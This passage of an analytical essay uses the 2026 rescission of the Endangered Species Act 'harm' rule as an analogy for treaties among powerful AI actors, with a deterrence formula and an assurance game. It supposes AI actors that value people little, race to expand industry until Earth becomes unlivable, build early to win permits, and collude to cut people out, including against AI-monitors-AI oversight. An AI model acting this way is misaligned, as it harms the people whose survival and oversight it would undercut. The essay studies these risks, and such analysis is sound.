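The Department of the Interior (2026) defends the rule as relief for landowners punished under the old definition for "indirect or speculative impacts". It stresses that directly killing or injuring listed animals remains illegal. Federal agencies must also still consult, so the rule matters most on private land where nobody needs federal money or a federal permit. It could spare some habitat, since owners who no longer fear that woodpeckers will bring restrictions have less reason to cut their pines early, though they also have less reason to keep the pines once woodpeckers arrive.

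By October 2026 seven lawsuits against the rule were pending in three federal districts, according to Mondaq's *Rescission Of The “Harm” Rule*, and the government had just filed its first answer. The plaintiffs include conservation groups, Indian tribes and 21 states.

The new reading could also affect the right whales that ships hit by accident. In Grist's *Trump is gutting the Endangered Species Act*, the law professor Delcianna Winders expects the government to argue that it can no longer impose speed limits on ships under the Act, because the crews do not mean to hit whales.

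### What a rule for AI actors would have to cover

A ban on killing people that followed the new reading of "take" would forbid AI actors to target anyone but would still allow them to run reactors until the harvests failed.

Even the old definition would be too weak, because it required proof that a particular act had killed or injured an animal. If a thousand AI actors each warmed the planet by a hundredth of a degree, the total would be ten degrees, but no court could determine which one had killed a particular farmer. The rule would have to limit the total and give each actor a share. If the limit for industry on Earth's surface were a hundred times humanity's current energy use, and forty actors held equal permits, each could use two and a half times what humanity uses now. One exempt actor using fifty times humanity's current energy use would take up half the total allowance.

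An actor that does not care about people will obey only if breaking the rule is a bad bet:

p × F > g

Here *g* is what it gains by breaking the rule, *p* is the chance of getting caught, and *F* is the penalty. If it would gain 10 and has a one-in-five chance of getting caught, the penalty has to be more than 50. If everything it owns is worth 40, no fine it could pay is large enough, and only better detection helps. With a one-in-two chance of getting caught, a penalty just above 20 would be enough.

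Violations might be easier to detect than whaling or poaching, because large amounts of waste heat are visible from orbit. Rapid growth would make enforcement harder. The Fish and Wildlife Service takes twelve years on average to decide on a listing, and if industry doubled every year, it would grow about 4,000-fold in that time. Penalties would also do little for people who had already lost their air or crops, so enforcers would have to step in while the factories were still being built.

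An AI actor that spends resources on inspections has less left for its own growth, and the others benefit whether or not they contribute. Underfunding is therefore as likely among AI actors as it has been in American conservation, unless the agreement requires every member to contribute.

AI actors could also act like the owners who cut their pines early. If they expected an agreement to allocate permits according to how much industry each already had, they would build as much as they could before it took effect. The negotiators could prevent this by basing the permits on how much industry each had at a past date.

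### Two AI actors in a race

The committee exempted the Gulf partly because of rivalry with Iran and Russia. AI actors in a race would have similar reasons to ask for exemptions, since an actor that held back alone would fall behind.

Suppose two equally strong AI actors, A and B, each choose whether to spare Earth or expand their industry without limit. An actor scores 5 points for its position if the two end up level, 8 if it gets ahead and 2 if it falls behind. Each also values a livable Earth at 5 points, but Earth stays livable only if both spare it. The first number in each cell is A's score and the second is B's.

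| | B spares | B expands |
|---|---|---|
| A spares | 10, 10 | 2, 8 |
| A expands | 8, 2 | 5, 5 |

If A knows that B will spare Earth, A does better to spare it too, scoring 10 points instead of 8. If A knows that B will expand, A does better to expand, scoring 5 instead of 2. Both outcomes are stable, but people survive only in the first. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each side mainly needs assurance that the other will spare Earth.

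How much assurance A needs follows from the scores. If *q* is the chance that B spares Earth, A expects 10*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from sparing and 8*q* + 5(1 − *q*) from expanding. Sparing is better when *q* is above 0.6. More generally, with *v* for the value that A places on a livable Earth and *d* for the points that it loses by falling behind (3 in this case), A spares if:

q > d / v

An actor that cares only slightly about people, with a *v* of 2, would expand even if it were certain that B would not, because it would value getting ahead more than people's survival.

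Verification works by reducing *d*. Suppose inspectors would notice within weeks that B had begun expanding, so that A could follow before the gap grew. The actor that fell behind would then score 4 instead of 2, and the one that got ahead would score 6 instead of 8. A would now spare Earth if it thought the chance that B would also spare it was above 20 percent. Even an actor with a *v* of 2 would spare Earth if it thought that chance was above 50 percent.

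For actors with a *v* of zero, only a penalty changes the result. If an actor that cared nothing for people were sure to lose 4 points for expanding, it would spare Earth whatever its rival did, because sparing would score 5 rather than 4 if the rival spared Earth, and 2 rather than 1 if the rival expanded. Any penalty above 3 is enough if it is certain, but if the chance of getting caught were one in two, the penalty would have to be above 6.

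It is hard to find someone to impose a punishment. If there are only two actors, A and B, only A can punish B. A would have to attack B's industry or cut off its supplies, and B could retaliate. A might also prefer to expand too instead of punishing B. A group of smaller actors could punish one of its members more credibly, but not a member stronger than all the others combined.

Assurance is also harder to get with more actors. If twenty rivals each have an independent 95 percent chance of sparing Earth, the chance that all of them do is only 36 percent. To reach the 60 percent that A needs in the table, each would have to be about 97.5 percent reliable. A clause that let any member leave whenever it judged its national security to be at risk would make that very hard to achieve, because in a race every member could claim such a risk.

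### Coordination that excludes people

Better inspections and penalties would help enforce any agreement among AI actors, including one that left people out. A treaty to limit waste heat could divide the entire allowance among AI actors and leave none for human farms and cities. Whales were in this position in 1946, when the governments that founded the International Whaling Commission were sharing them out to make possible "the orderly development of the whaling industry".

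The table includes no moves by people, so it leaves out a further danger, that rival AI actors could collude against them. As long as people own factories, land and chips, rival AI actors have a reason to compete for their cooperation. If access to human factories is worth 3 points to each of two rivals, each will keep raising its offer until it is close to 3. If the two agree not to bid against each other, they can offer almost nothing. Rivals might also report each other's violations to people, and developers who use one AI system to monitor another depend on the two not colluding.

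Coordination among AI actors is therefore good for people if enough of those actors value people, or if people still have enough power to take part in the agreement. Otherwise, it could remove the last advantage people get from the actors' rivalry. To keep their part in the agreement, people would need their own inspectors and a vote on any later exemption.
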